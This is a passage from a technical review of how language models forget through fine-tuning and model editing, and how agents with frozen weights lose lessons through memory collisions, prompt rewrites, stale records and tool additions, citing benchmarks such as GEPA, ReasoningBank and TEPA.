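ROME edits one layer. Nearly every edit worked at first, but the model gradually lost earlier edits and altered neighbouring facts. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit made the model forget nearly all the previous ones and left it unable to do ordinary language tasks. Gupta and colleagues traced the collapse to particular facts, and editing one of these disabled the model even when it was the first edit. MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers and collapsed later, after about 1,400 edits.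 In both cases the edited layers had drifted so far from their original values that the layers around them could no longer use their output.

### What newer models lose

These models are several generations old, but newer models forget too. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions. Its accuracy on chemistry rose from 32.1% to 66.2%, but its average on six general benchmarks fell from 65.5% to 53.4%. Among these benchmarks, its MMLU score fell by 7 points, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 74.3% to 35.3%, and its score on one commonsense test rose slightly.

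That pattern fits a view that Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren (2026), in *CaLLM*, cite from earlier work, that much of the damage is to the model's ability to recognise what a task asks for, while its knowledge survives. If this is right, some of the damage should be easy to repair. Shenfeld and colleagues got the average back up to 60.2% with a second round of training, in which the model practised on general prompts with guidance from the original model. But that round could also have retaught lost knowledge, so the result doesn't settle the question.

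How much a model forgets also depends on the model. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, fine-tuned two 3-billion-weight models on four areas of mathematics in turn. They measured forgetting as the drop from a model's best score on an area to its final one. The Llama model forgot 4.4 points and the Qwen model 42.4. Qwen's scores on the first three areas peaked at about 64% on average and ended at 22%, below the 32% it scored before this training. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems outside the training sequence, Qwen fell from 63.0% to 7.6%. Llama fell from 67.5% to 46.4%, a large loss that its small forgetting score does not include.

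Liu and colleagues also trained both models by reinforcement learning on three agent tasks in turn (household chores in a text world, online shopping and search). Each model forgot only about 1.5 points, and arithmetic scores barely changed. The tasks were different, so this is not a clean comparison of training methods. A plausible explanation for the low forgetting is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model itself produced, while imitation pulls it towards answers from another source. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the effect of imitation, in which continued training drives the probability of old correct solutions that conflict with the new task towards zero.

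All these newer models are small, and the results may not carry over to the much larger ones behind commercial assistants.

### Ways to forget less, and what they require

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps 2% of the training data from each earlier task and replays it at widening intervals, measured by how far the weights have moved. One "day" is the distance the weights travel in the first 24 training steps, and replay comes after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 such days, and so on. During replay, a penalty also holds the weights near their values at the end of the previous task.

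Feng and colleagues compared this with other methods on Qwen3-0.6B, using adapters for all of them. One of the other methods, O-LoRA, confines each new task's adapter to directions that earlier tasks did not use. Joint training on all tasks at once serves as the upper limit. Each cell shows the average final score, then backward transfer.

| Method | 15 instruction tasks | 15 mixed tasks | 5 classification tasks |
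|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 8.2 / −27.4 | 36.0 / −17.5 | 47.2 / −12.6 |
| EWC penalty | 32.9 / −18.6 | 44.8 / −13.8 | 51.0 / −10.3 |
| O-LoRA | 23.7 / −17.5 | 54.1 / −12.4 | 59.4 / −7.9 |
| Simple mixed replay | 34.6 / −14.1 | 65.1 / −11.4 | 65.8 / −8.0 |
| FOREVER | 42.1 / −2.9 | 69.4 / −5.0 | 72.9 / −4.7 |
| Joint training | 48.2 | 77.8 | 77.4 |

Replay outperforms methods that use no old data, and a good schedule closes much of the remaining gap to joint training. But these scores cover only the tasks in the sequence. To protect the model's other abilities, a deployer would need a sample of the developer's training data, which companies adapting someone else's model rarely have. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, add that replay scales badly because the amount of data to rehearse grows as the model learns more.

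Penalties need less data but reduce forgetting less. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies an EWC-like penalty to adapters and cuts forgetting by about 4 percentage points. Raising the penalty reduces forgetting further, but the model learns less or more slowly, much as in the one-weight example. The method still needs a substitute for the original training data to estimate which weights matter, and a broader substitute works better.

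Shenfeld and colleagues avoid old data altogether with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses the model as its own teacher. The teacher sees the question x together with a worked example d, and the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training pulls its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. In its basic form, the loss is

L(θ) = E[log π(y | x; θ) − log π(y | x, d)], averaged over answers y that the student writes

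The loss is zero when the model answers the same way without the example as with it, though in practice a reversed version of the loss worked better. Because the target comes from the model itself, it is closer to what the model already does. On a tool-use task, the teacher's distance from the original model was 0.68 on a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

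After the chemistry training, SDFT left the general average at 64.5%, almost where it started, and chemistry at 70.2%, better than ordinary fine-tuning. Instruction following still fell from 74.3% to 66.8%. The method requires good demonstrations, about two and a half times the computation, and a model that learns well from examples in its context. With a 3-billion-weight model, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It was also poor at changing the form of a model's answers, such as making a model reason step by step when it had not done so before.

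Sparse memory fine-tuning attacks the sharing of weights itself. Lin and colleagues replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a pool of a million small slots, of which each token reads about a hundred. (Despite the name, this is fine-tuning and not external memory.) Updating every slot that the new text reads still caused forgetting, since some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. So they rank the slots by

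score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] · log[(|B| + 1) / (b(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is how often the model reads slot i while processing the new text, |B| is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (1,000), and b(i) is the number of those batches in which the model reads the slot. A slot that the model reads in every batch scores 0, however often it reads that slot for the new text. If the model reads a slot in only 9 batches, the score is that slot's share of the reads for the new text multiplied by 4.6. Training then changes only the few hundred slots with the highest scores.

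Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its F1 score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with an adapter and 11% with sparse updates, which learned the new facts at least as well. Sparse updates require a model with a memory layer and a sample of background text. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that lack them, again with little forgetting. Both approaches require access to the weights, which rules out most commercial models.

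Reducing forgetting does not always make training worthwhile. Liu and colleagues rewrote each new maths problem as an instance of a procedure the model already knew, which cut Qwen's forgetting from 42.4 points to 7.1. But Qwen's average score over the four areas was then 25.1%, slightly below the 26.3% it scored with no training.

The last option is a separate adapter for each task. Training one adapter cannot change another, so it causes no forgetting, provided that the system knows which adapter each question needs. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's separate digit networks got a backward transfer of 0 this way, but every test image came with a label naming its task, which customers' questions lack.

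Celik and colleagues use a router instead of a label to choose the adapter. The frozen model, with its adapters switched off, computes an average embedding for a batch of prompts, and the router compares this with a stored embedding for each adapter. If the nearest is close enough, the system loads that adapter. Otherwise it starts a new one or, when the pool is full, overwrites the least used one. When data from many tasks arrived in small interleaved chunks, a moderate number of shared adapters did better than either one per task or one for everything, because similar tasks benefited from sharing. But the router chooses once per task or chunk, so it relies on questions of one kind arriving together. A help desk gets refund and password questions one at a time and in any order, so the system would have to pick an adapter from the wording of each question. This is the same problem as finding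 the right record in a text store.

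## How an agent with frozen weights can still forget

Writing to an external memory changes no weights, so it cannot cause the forgetting that fine-tuning causes. But if a shop's assistant explained password resets correctly in March and gets them wrong in June, it has forgotten something from the customers' point of view, even though its weights haven't changed. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* that most tests examine an agent as if it were newly installed. An agent with frozen weights keeps changing after installation as it compresses its history, searches a growing store, revises facts and goes through maintenance.

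An agent can lose a lesson in three ways. A later edit can destroy the record, as when a model condensed its AppWorld playbook to almost nothing. The record can also survive but stop reaching the context because the search ranks newer records above it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls this functional forgetting. Finally, a record written for one task can be retrieved during another and mislead the model.

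An agent's memory can fail in several ways that look like the same wrong answer to a customer. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes four checks to tell them apart: whether the store still holds the record, whether the search finds it, whether the model uses it, and whether using it improves the result. The remedy depends on which check fails. A backup can restore a deleted record, but it doesn't help if the search ranks the record too low. Finding the record may not be enough, since *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) notes that several records relevant to one question can differ in how current or authoritative they are.

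### What a wrong retrieval costs

The one-weight example shows how accurate the search has to be. Task A needs w = 1 and task B needs w = −1, and no single value of w brings the average loss below 1. Suppose the system instead keeps two records, one for each task, and sets w to whatever the retrieved record says. With the right record the loss is 0. With the wrong one it is (−1 − 1)² = 4. If the search picks the wrong record at rate e, then

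expected loss = (1 − e) · 0 + e · 4 = 4e

At e = 0.1 the loss is 0.4, much lower than any single weight can achieve. At e = 0.25 it is 1, the same as the compromise at w = 0 that penalised training reaches. At e = 0.5 the store picks between its two records at random, and the loss is 2. Plain training on B gives the same average loss by forgetting the old task completely, with a loss of 0 on the new task and 4 on the old one.

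The example is harsher than real use because a language model can ignore a record that doesn't fit, and a system can retrieve nothing and rely on what the frozen model already knows. Experiments are needed to measure how much damage wrong records do in practice.

### Four streams of changing tasks

The most direct test so far comes from Google DeepMind and the Mila institute in Montreal. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, ran agents on Gemini 3.6 Flash, with its weights frozen, through streams of tasks that changed in kind along the way. They drew the tasks from three benchmarks: BIRD, where the agent writes database queries, BFCL, where it carries out requests by calling software functions, and ScienceWorld, where it does simulated experiments in a text world. Each block of a stream held 50 training tasks of one kind:

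- topic drift: questions about three BIRD databases in turn, on Formula 1 (BIRD-F1), a programming forum (BIRD-Code) and thrombosis (BIRD-TP)
- workflow drift: BFCL-Miss, where the user leaves out details that the agent must ask for, then BFCL-Base, where the user supplies everything
- domain drift: ScienceWorld, then BFCL-Base, then BIRD-F1
- compound drift: BIRD-Code, BIRD-F1, BFCL-Miss and BFCL-Base

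The agent kept one harness throughout a stream of tasks. It learned only whether each task had succeeded, and nobody told it when the kind of task changed.

The experiment compared three ways of updating the harness. ReasoningBank added a lesson to its store after each task and retrieved the most similar one for each new task. GEPA rewrote a section of the system prompt. Meta-Harness (Lee et al., 2026) had a coding agent edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the control code, and kept an edit only if accuracy improved on validation tasks from the current block.

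Let A(t, k) be the agent's accuracy on held-out tasks of kind k after t training tasks, and let Bₖ be its accuracy on them before any learning. The block for kind k ends at position τₖ, and the stream ends at T. Plasticity is the average gain on each kind of task at the end of its own block:

P = (1/K) Σₖ [A(τₖ, k) − Bₖ]

Stability adds up two kinds of loss. Interference, Iₖ, is how far accuracy on kind k falls below Bₖ before the agent has trained on it, averaged over the earlier checkpoints. Forgetting, Fₖ, is the drop from the end of the kind's own block to the end of the stream:

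Fₖ = max(0, A(τₖ, k) − A(T, k))

S = −(1/K) Σₖ (Iₖ + Fₖ)

A stability (S) of 0 is perfect. Backward transfer has no counterpart to Iₖ because it covers only changes after the agent has learned a task. It also allows a gain on one old task to cancel a loss on another. S does not allow this.

On workflow drift, for example, GEPA gained 15.5 points on BFCL-Miss and 6.5 on BFCL-Base, so P was 11.0. It then lost 13.0 points on BFCL-Miss and nothing on BFCL-Base, so S was −6.5.

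Averaged over the four streams, in percentage points:

| Method | Gain at the end of the stream | Plasticity P | Stability S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +2.5 | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| GEPA | +3.7 | +6.2 | −4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | +1.4 | +2.2 | −2.1 |

On average, all three methods improved the agent, but the gains were small. Under topic drift there was almost no gain (+0.3 for ReasoningBank, −1.7 for GEPA and −1.5 for Meta-Harness). Most individual scores come from 400 attempts (eight at each of 50 held-out tasks), so a difference of a point or two could be chance. Chance also pushes S below zero, because the formula counts falls in score and ignores rises.

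Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods trade stability for plasticity. This follows partly from the definitions, because an agent that gains nothing in its own block has no gain to lose later. Meta-Harness, for example, looked very stable on topic and workflow drift (−0.3 and −0.5) only because its validation check rejected at least half of the proposed edits. Without the check, stability fell to −3.1 and −5.5.

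None of these experiments trained weights, so they can't show whether a store forgets less than fine-tuning on the same tasks. They do suggest that the damage is limited. By the end of the four streams, no method had left any kind of task more than 3.5 points below the unassisted agent, and when the tasks were mixed at random the worst result was 4.5 points below. The Qwen model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned ended about ten points below its starting scores on the earlier areas of mathematics. A bad memory can stop an agent from using an ability well, but the ability is still in the weights, and deleting the memory lets the agent use it well again.

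### Two kinds of request that look the same

BFCL-Miss and BFCL-Base tasks use the same functions and nearly the same wording. For a shop assistant, a BFCL-Miss task would be "Please return my jacket", where the assistant has to ask for the order number. A BFCL-Base task would be "Please return the jacket from order 5512", where the assistant should go ahead, and asking a needless question counts against it. Before any learning, the agent called functions with guessed details on more than 90% of the BFCL-Miss tasks and asked for the missing details on about 5%.

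Training on BFCL-Miss first and BFCL-Base second gave these results, in points above the unassisted agent:

| Method | BFCL-Miss, after its own block | BFCL-Miss, at the end | BFCL-Base, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +12.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| GEPA | +15.5 | +2.5 | +6.5 |
| Meta-Harness | +9.5 | +11.5 | −2.0 |

GEPA lost its gain on BFCL-Miss because it overwrote its own instructions. During the BFCL-Miss block it wrote instructions to ask for missing details, and the agent then asked on 29.8% of those tasks. During the next block GEPA rewrote the instructions to favour calling functions immediately, and the rate fell to 11.2%. Meta-Harness kept its gain on BFCL-Miss but learned nothing useful about BFCL-Base. On compound drift, it did accept an edit during the last block, which replaced the rule about asking in three files. Clarifying questions on BFCL-Miss fell from 60.8%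 of tasks to 8.5%, and accuracy fell by 10.2 points.

ReasoningBank still had all its BFCL-Miss lessons in the store at the end of the stream, but its search could no longer reliably find them. Chen and colleagues call this failure retrieval collision. For a BFCL-Miss question, the nearest stored BFCL-Miss question had an average cosine similarity of 0.837 and the nearest BFCL-Base question 0.840, so the choice between them was almost random. At that point, 52% of BFCL-Miss tasks retrieved a BFCL-Base lesson, which was to act, and 46% of BFCL-Base tasks retrieved a BFCL-Miss lesson, which was to ask. In the one-weight example, error rates like these would eliminate the store's advantage over plain training.

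Refusing any record below a similarity threshold would not help here, because no threshold can reliably separate 0.837 from 0.840. It would help when tasks are unrelated. ReasoningBank always retrieved something, so before a block of one kind of task began, every task of that kind received a lesson about something else. In the compound stream, the agent read advice on database queries while handling BFCL-Miss requests and scored up to 3.2 points below its unassisted accuracy. Similarity was around 0.56 to 0.63 between different benchmarks and 0.77 to 0.95 within one kind of task, so a threshold of 0.7 would have blocked that advice. It would also have blocked lessons from one BIRD database for another (0.60 to 0.64), some of which might have been useful.

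The collision happens because the memory matches records by topic, and external memories can match in other ways. CASCADE's reranker reads the question together with each candidate record, so it could in principle learn to match a request without an order number to the lessons about asking for missing details. A single better lesson would also prevent the collision: "ask for a required detail only if the customer has not given it." This resembles the one-weight example with a second weight added, where one setting suits both tasks but training on B alone doesn't reach it. When Chen and colleagues mixed all four kinds of task at random, Meta-Harness gained 5.2 points on BFCL-Miss and 3.8 on BFCL-Base, so one harness can work for both. An agent that sees only one kind of task at a time has no reason to write the conditional rule.

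### When every task reads the same text

Each change GEPA made to the prompt affected every later task, so GEPA learned the most in every stream but also did the most harm to tasks that had not started yet. After two blocks of BIRD, its prompt included instructions to explore the database and test commands before answering. On BFCL-Miss, these instructions encouraged the agent to look things up instead of asking the user, and accuracy fell 6.8 points below the starting level before the agent had trained on any BFCL tasks.

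The other loss came from competition for space. On topic drift, the rules that GEPA wrote for BIRD-F1 took up the whole strategy section after the first block, 75.2% of it after the second and 40.2% after the third. The agent's gain on BIRD-F1 fell from 7.5 points to 3.5 and then to −2.0. On compound drift, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice, totaling 3,386 characters, into one section of 1,034 characters. The 4-point gain on BIRD-F1 was gone by the end of the stream.

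Forgetting isn't inevitable. On domain drift, GEPA kept all six of its ScienceWorld sections word for word and added new ones around them, so the text grew from 4,372 to 7,621 characters and the agent forgot nothing from earlier blocks. But nothing in GEPA requires it to keep earlier sections, and in the compound stream it didn't.

Randomly mixing all four kinds of task, the standard way to reduce forgetting in weights, lowered GEPA's final gain from 5.8 points to 0.9, because updates for different tasks kept competing for the same prompt. ReasoningBank's gain fell only from 2.8 points to 2.3.

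A better acceptance test might help more. Meta-Harness tests each edit only on tasks from the current block, so an edit that ruins an older skill can pass. Rerunning tasks kept from earlier, as Kang and colleagues do with their historical anchors, would catch some of these edits, but it can't protect performance on kinds of tasks that haven't arrived yet.

### Old records that the search stops finding

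Collision requires two tasks that look alike, but an agent can also fail to retrieve a record because the store has added too many newer ones. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) call this memory dilution in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*. They gave an agent 200 training tasks of one type and then 200 of another, with one store for both, and tested it on 100 held-out tasks of each type.

One pair of task types came from BabyAI, a grid world with simple instructions. The first type mixed three goals (go to an object, pick one up, open a door), and the second always asked the agent to find an object. The second type produced many near-identical lessons about searching the grid methodically. When Hu and colleagues retested the first type, the agent often retrieved these instead of the lessons it had learned for that task. Accuracy on the first type fell by 10 points in the design that stored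 every lesson as a separate record, but didn't fall in a design that bundled all the lessons from one task into one record.

They read this as the old trade-off between learning and retention, since the design with separate records also gained the most on the second task type, 15 points, from having learned the first. But that gain took the agent from 32% to 47%, still below the 49% it scored with no memory, while the bundled design reached 55%. On the first task type, the design with separate records fell from 75.5% to 65.5%, the bundled design's score throughout. Both ended below the 70% the agent scored without memory. With only two runs per design, differences of a few points could be luck, but bundling seems to have been at least as good a choice on these tasks.

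What a record contains also affects how much it harms performance on a different task. The other pair of task types came from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, where the agent first learned to put an object somewhere, then to put a clean object somewhere. A log of the first chore shows the agent taking the object and setting it down without washing it. When Hu and colleagues stored full logs, having learned the first chore cut accuracy on the second from 80.5% to 71.0%. When they stored short general lessons, the same experience raised accuracy from 65.5% to 72.0%. On the tasks that the unassisted model failed, the loss with full logs was 26.1 points, perhaps because the model relied most on its memory where it had no good plan.

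The best memory design for one kind of task may not be the best for a changing mix of tasks. Full logs beat lessons by 15 points when the agent did only the second chore, so a benchmark with only that kind of task would have made full logs look like the better design.

In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in memory testing: many benchmarks line up tasks without checking whether anything learned in one is useful in the next. AgentCL builds task sequences in which later tasks reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, and compares them with ordinary sequences. In coding, research and language tasks, the ordinary sequences hardly distinguished one memory design from another, while the controlled ones clearly showed which designs learned more. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes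 lowered performance. A company whose customers rarely ask related questions should expect results closer to these.

### New tools and helpers

An agent can get worse at old tasks even if it stores nothing. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) kept the model and its instructions fixed and gave the agent additional resources in three to six stages. Depending on the stream, these were tools, skill files, or specialist agents to which a lead agent could hand work. Old tasks stayed the same, and everything needed to solve them remained available. Each stage began with an agent that had no memory of the previous stage, so any loss on old tasks came from the additions alone.

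The worst losses, measured by a relative version of backward transfer, were 5.3% after adding tools, 4.0% after adding skills and 34.7% after adding specialist agents. The 34.7% loss amounts to less than two percentage points, because the agent passed only about 4 to 5% of the tasks on that benchmark. The loss with skills may be small partly because agents running on GPT-5 hardly opened the skill files.

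On a set of simulated office tasks, an agent passed 30.2% with the whole tool catalogue and 26.0% with only the tools each task required, so the extra options did not simply distract it. With the whole catalogue, it used almost three times as many tokens.

In systems with specialist agents, Ke and colleagues compared which specialists the lead agent called before and after an expansion. The set changed by 13% on old tasks that the lead agent still solved and by 25% on those it now failed. The lead agent had mostly stopped calling some specialists it had previously used with success, rather than switching to new ones. For example, adding a gift-card assistant to a shop's system could lead it to leave out the payments assistant on an ordinary refund, even though neither the payments assistant nor the refund instructions had changed.

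Memory helped in only some of these settings. On the office tasks with the growing tool catalogue, ReasoningBank raised the pass rate from 30.2% to 36.9%. On the harder benchmark, the agent scored 11.1% with ReasoningBank and 12.2% without memory.

### Keeping an update where it belongs

Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, argues that stability depends on overlap: how often old questions retrieve the part of the memory that an update changed. A rough formula makes this concrete. If an update changes what the model reads for a share q of old questions, and accuracy on those questions changes by d, then accuracy on the old task changes by

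q · d

A prompt that every task reads has a q of 1. On domain drift, ReasoningBank had a q of 0 and forgot nothing, because no task retrieved a lesson from another domain once its own block had filled the store. On workflow drift, its q was 0.52 for BFCL-Miss and accuracy fell by 8.0 points, so d was about −15, assuming that the other questions were unaffected. GEPA's d on the same tasks was −13. A wrong lesson therefore did about as much damage in either system, but ReasoningBank lost less accuracy overall because its wrong lessons reached only about half the questions.

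Dividing the store is the obvious way to lower q. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired code over 12 rounds in which families of similar tasks recurred. The agent tested each proposed skill by running code, filed it under its task family and retrieved it only for that family. With the skills held fixed, restricting retrieval to the task's family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further comparisons with the tasks in random order, the divided store scored 0.063 higher than one shared store. It scored 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory, which therefore did slightly better than the agent with the shared store.

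This design requires identifying the family each task belongs to. Recurring types of code repair are easier to sort than BFCL-Miss and BFCL-Base, which a system that sorts by topic would put in the same family.

| Design | Where an update takes effect | How older tasks lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt or workspace (GEPA, Meta-Harness) | Every task | Later edits compress or reverse earlier rules, and new rules mislead unrelated tasks |
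| Playbook with separate bullets (ACE) | Every task | Old bullets survive, but every task reads the new ones too |
| One store searched by similarity (ReasoningBank) | Tasks with similar wording | Similar tasks retrieve each other's lessons, and repetitive records crowd out rare ones |
| Store divided by task family | Tasks in one family | A task sorted into the wrong family gets the wrong lessons |

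Operators sometimes want a change to apply widely. For example, a new return limit has to reach every customer it affects, however they word the question. Putting the limit in a playbook guarantees this, but the limit is then also in the model's prompt when someone asks about a password. Advice about handling one kind of request, such as whether to ask for an order number before acting, is safer in a record that only those requests retrieve.

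## Stale, wrong and unused records

A shop's AI assistant can find the relevant record for a question and still answer wrongly because the record is bad. A record of a ticket settled under the 60-day return limit became stale when the shop changed the limit. Another record may have been wrong from the start, for instance if the assistant blamed a refused refund on a clearance sale when the real cause was the new limit. Other records are correct but make no difference, such as advice to check the order before replying when the model would have done so anyway.

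Stale, wrong and useless records also need different remedies. A system can withdraw a stale record only after someone or something notices that the fact has changed. Finding a wrong record requires comparing it with the evidence behind it, and finding a useless one requires running the same agent without its memory.

### Facts that expire

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, measured how much harm stale records can do. In each of 50 simulated streams, an agent had to pick the right tool for 160 tasks. After a stable stretch and a stretch of light drift, the accepted tool changed without notice for 40 tasks. On those tasks, an agent with an append-only memory, which keeps every record searchable, succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory.

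These figures apply only to the reversal; the append-only memory did well while the old tool still worked. A deterministic script carried out the tasks instead of a language model, so the system had no way to question an old record. A second experiment ran real tools on real files and gave nearly the same numbers (20.3% and 29.8%), but a script again made the choices.

The reasoning behind the result does apply to language models. Suppose the search returns a stale record with probability ξ, and the agent follows it with probability η. Compared with a store that has withdrawn the record, the error rate is then higher by at least

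ξ · η

Let b be the accuracy that the store's current records add over having no memory. Memory lowers accuracy overall when ξη exceeds b. If 80% of return questions retrieve a 60-day ticket and the model follows half of those tickets, the old tickets lower accuracy by 40 points, so the current records would have to add more than 40 points for memory to help.

TEPA, the proposed remedy, files each record under a key ("return limit") with a value ("60 days"). Two records conflict when they share a key and differ in value. The system counts the observations that support a record, s, and those that contradict it, f, and estimates the chance that the record still holds as

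(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA withdraws a record if the long-run estimate of its success rate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if its recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three outcomes. The long-run estimate reacts slowly when an established rule changes. If a 60-day rule had held for 12 refunds, the estimate would fall below 0.3 only after 30 refusals, whereas the check on recent outcomes would catch the change after a few. Withdrawn records go to an archive that people can read but the search does not. TEPA succeeded on 95.0% of the reversal tasks, and on 21.1% without the withdrawal step.

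Last-write-wins, a rule that replaces the old value with the newest one, scored 21.0%, the same as append-only. In this experiment it saved only successful attempts, and an agent that keeps following a stale record has few successes to save. CASCADE also stores only successes, so it could miss the shop's new limit.

Overwriting works well when a stream of text states each change explicitly. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues also tested a real model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on 300 questions about facts that later statements had updated. It answered 58.3% correctly from an append-only store and 89.0% from either TEPA or last-write-wins. When user preferences reversed, however, an agent with append-only memory succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no memory. A version of TEPA that tests new records before trusting them avoided that drop, but over the whole stream it did no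 better than the agent with no memory.

Language models sometimes answer from an outdated record even when the current one is also in the context. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of two models on 74 questions, with the current fact always in the context beside either an unrelated memory or an expired fact. The prompt specified which statement came later. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly beside the unrelated memory. Beside the expired fact, Qwen2.5 answered 33 correctly and Qwen3, a newer model, answered 65, and both gave the expired fact in every answer they got wrong.

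The test is probably harder than a changed return limit would be. In one example, the "current" fact is that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the expired fact is that Pierre Beaumarchais did, which is true. The model's training favors the expired fact in that example, but no model learned this shop's return limit in training.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) provisionally recommends a memory that overwrites old values for facts that change, such as addresses, settings and schedules. In its tests, agents whose memory only accumulated records saw old and new values side by side, without timestamps to choose between them. They averaged the two, asked which to use, or picked the stale one.

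Letting a model edit the store introduces further errors. *StaleBench* (2026) reports a test in which a model updating one fact also deleted facts about unrelated people and things. For 13.3% of the facts, the search returned neither the old version nor the new one. In another test, a larger model added its own world knowledge to the store, including events that the source statements never mentioned. A reader model then answered 61.3% of questions correctly from those records, compared with 83.3% from records written by a smaller model. Most of the errors matched neither the old fact nor the new one, and hardly any were stale values.

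Databases solved a similar problem long ago by keeping old entries and marking them as superseded. *MoM* (2026) argues that this is harder for an agent because the keys come from free text instead of a fixed table design, the writer is a language model that makes mistakes, and the reader has room for only a few records. TEPA's results support this. Its test streams came with clean keys, and corrupting 20% of them lowered success in the reversal from 95.0% to 77.7%. On questions that require chaining several facts, TEPA scored 4%, compared with 8% for the append-only store.

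All of these systems also need some sign that a fact has changed. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that an earlier benchmark of stale procedures handed the agent a typed notice of each change. But a payment provider may, without notice, start rejecting a form of request that worked last week. The shop's assistant would then have to work out from the rejections that its saved procedure is obsolete, rather than assume that one customer's card failed.

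### Notes that were wrong when written

A model that writes its own memory has to select what to save before it is clear what will matter, and some of what it saves will be false. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes tests of this with several versions of Claude.

*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes a test in which an agent answered questions about a database and could learn from the ones it got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down guesses that it had not tested. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to verify its guesses, and its files held the verified rules, past answers and warnings about traps. The later Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained clearly from their memory. A later session has no easy way to tell a guess from a finding, and an operator who upgrades the model also inherits the guesses in the old store.

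Another test had Claude play the video game Pokémon Red, in which players collect badges as they progress. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду* (2026) gives the fullest figures, for two models after about 10,000 steps:

| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory files | 413 | 10 |
| Characters stored | about 978,000 | about 43,400 |
| Badges won | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 saved almost everything it came across. Much of this soon went out of date, and the model later spent its effort searching through what it had saved. Fable 5 kept mainly strategies, plans, current goals and conclusions it had reached, in nine files by 杨's count.

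Fable 5 is a far stronger model and would probably have won more badges even without notes, so the table doesn't prove that a small memory beats a large one or that newer models gain more from memory. Measuring what memory adds would require also running each model without its notes. The gain on the database questions is better evidence that newer models gain more from memory.

Instructions also matter, and they don't carry over between models. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, reports from the same research that more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641 in one experiment, while stronger models often did better with broad goals. According to 杨, telling a model to record only its failures reduced the benefit of memory.

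The clearest case of a wrong record also comes from Pokémon. Claude noted the wrong location for a building near Mt. Moon, a cave on the route to the next city. It then kept misjudging its own position and returning to ground it had already covered. Between sessions, a consolidation pass compared the notes with the original log of play, found the mistake and corrected it. Claude then got through the cave and reached the city, which it never did in the run that kept the faulty note. This is one incident in one game, but the two runs differed in whether the note was corrected, so it is better evidence about memory than the badge counts are. The consolidation pass could find the mistake only because the original log had been kept.

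Consolidation can also produce new material from the records. InternetUA describes a test on about 350,000 internal documents (roughly 420 million tokens) from the company Stainless. Claude built a wiki from them over 128 sessions, and accuracy on 25 test questions rose from 13% to 48%. A Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), reports a different comparison, also on 25 questions about company documents. Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with the wiki and search together, and 53% with search alone. If the two sets of questions are the same, the wiki is useful alongside search but doesn't replace it. With only 25 questions, the eight-point gain could also be partly luck.

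The gain was larger on questions about mergers that needed facts from several documents, where a wiki met 87% of the criteria and search met 73%. The wiki brought no clear benefit on a task where one document usually held the answer, and building and maintaining it still took computation. Shared memory can also lose facts when agents update it at the same time. Lorica describes agents that updated a single table of contract terms this way and kept only 41 of the 57 facts they needed. With one page per contract and the terms quoted word for word, they kept all 57.

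### True records that don't help

An agent's saved records can be correct without being useful to it. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures whether they are useful. It uses puzzles from ARC, in which the solver must infer from examples the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. Each of 25 puzzles came up eight times, with long gaps and a new grid each time, so the agent could reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer. A label told the agent which puzzle it was facing.

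The agent paid one point for each wrong answer and one for each worked example it asked for, up to eight of each. A solved puzzle cost whatever the agent had spent, and a failure cost the full 16. After the stream, Lenton and colleagues froze the agent's memory and tested it on fresh grids for the same puzzles. They then compared its spending, U, with that of the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle, U₀:

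S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

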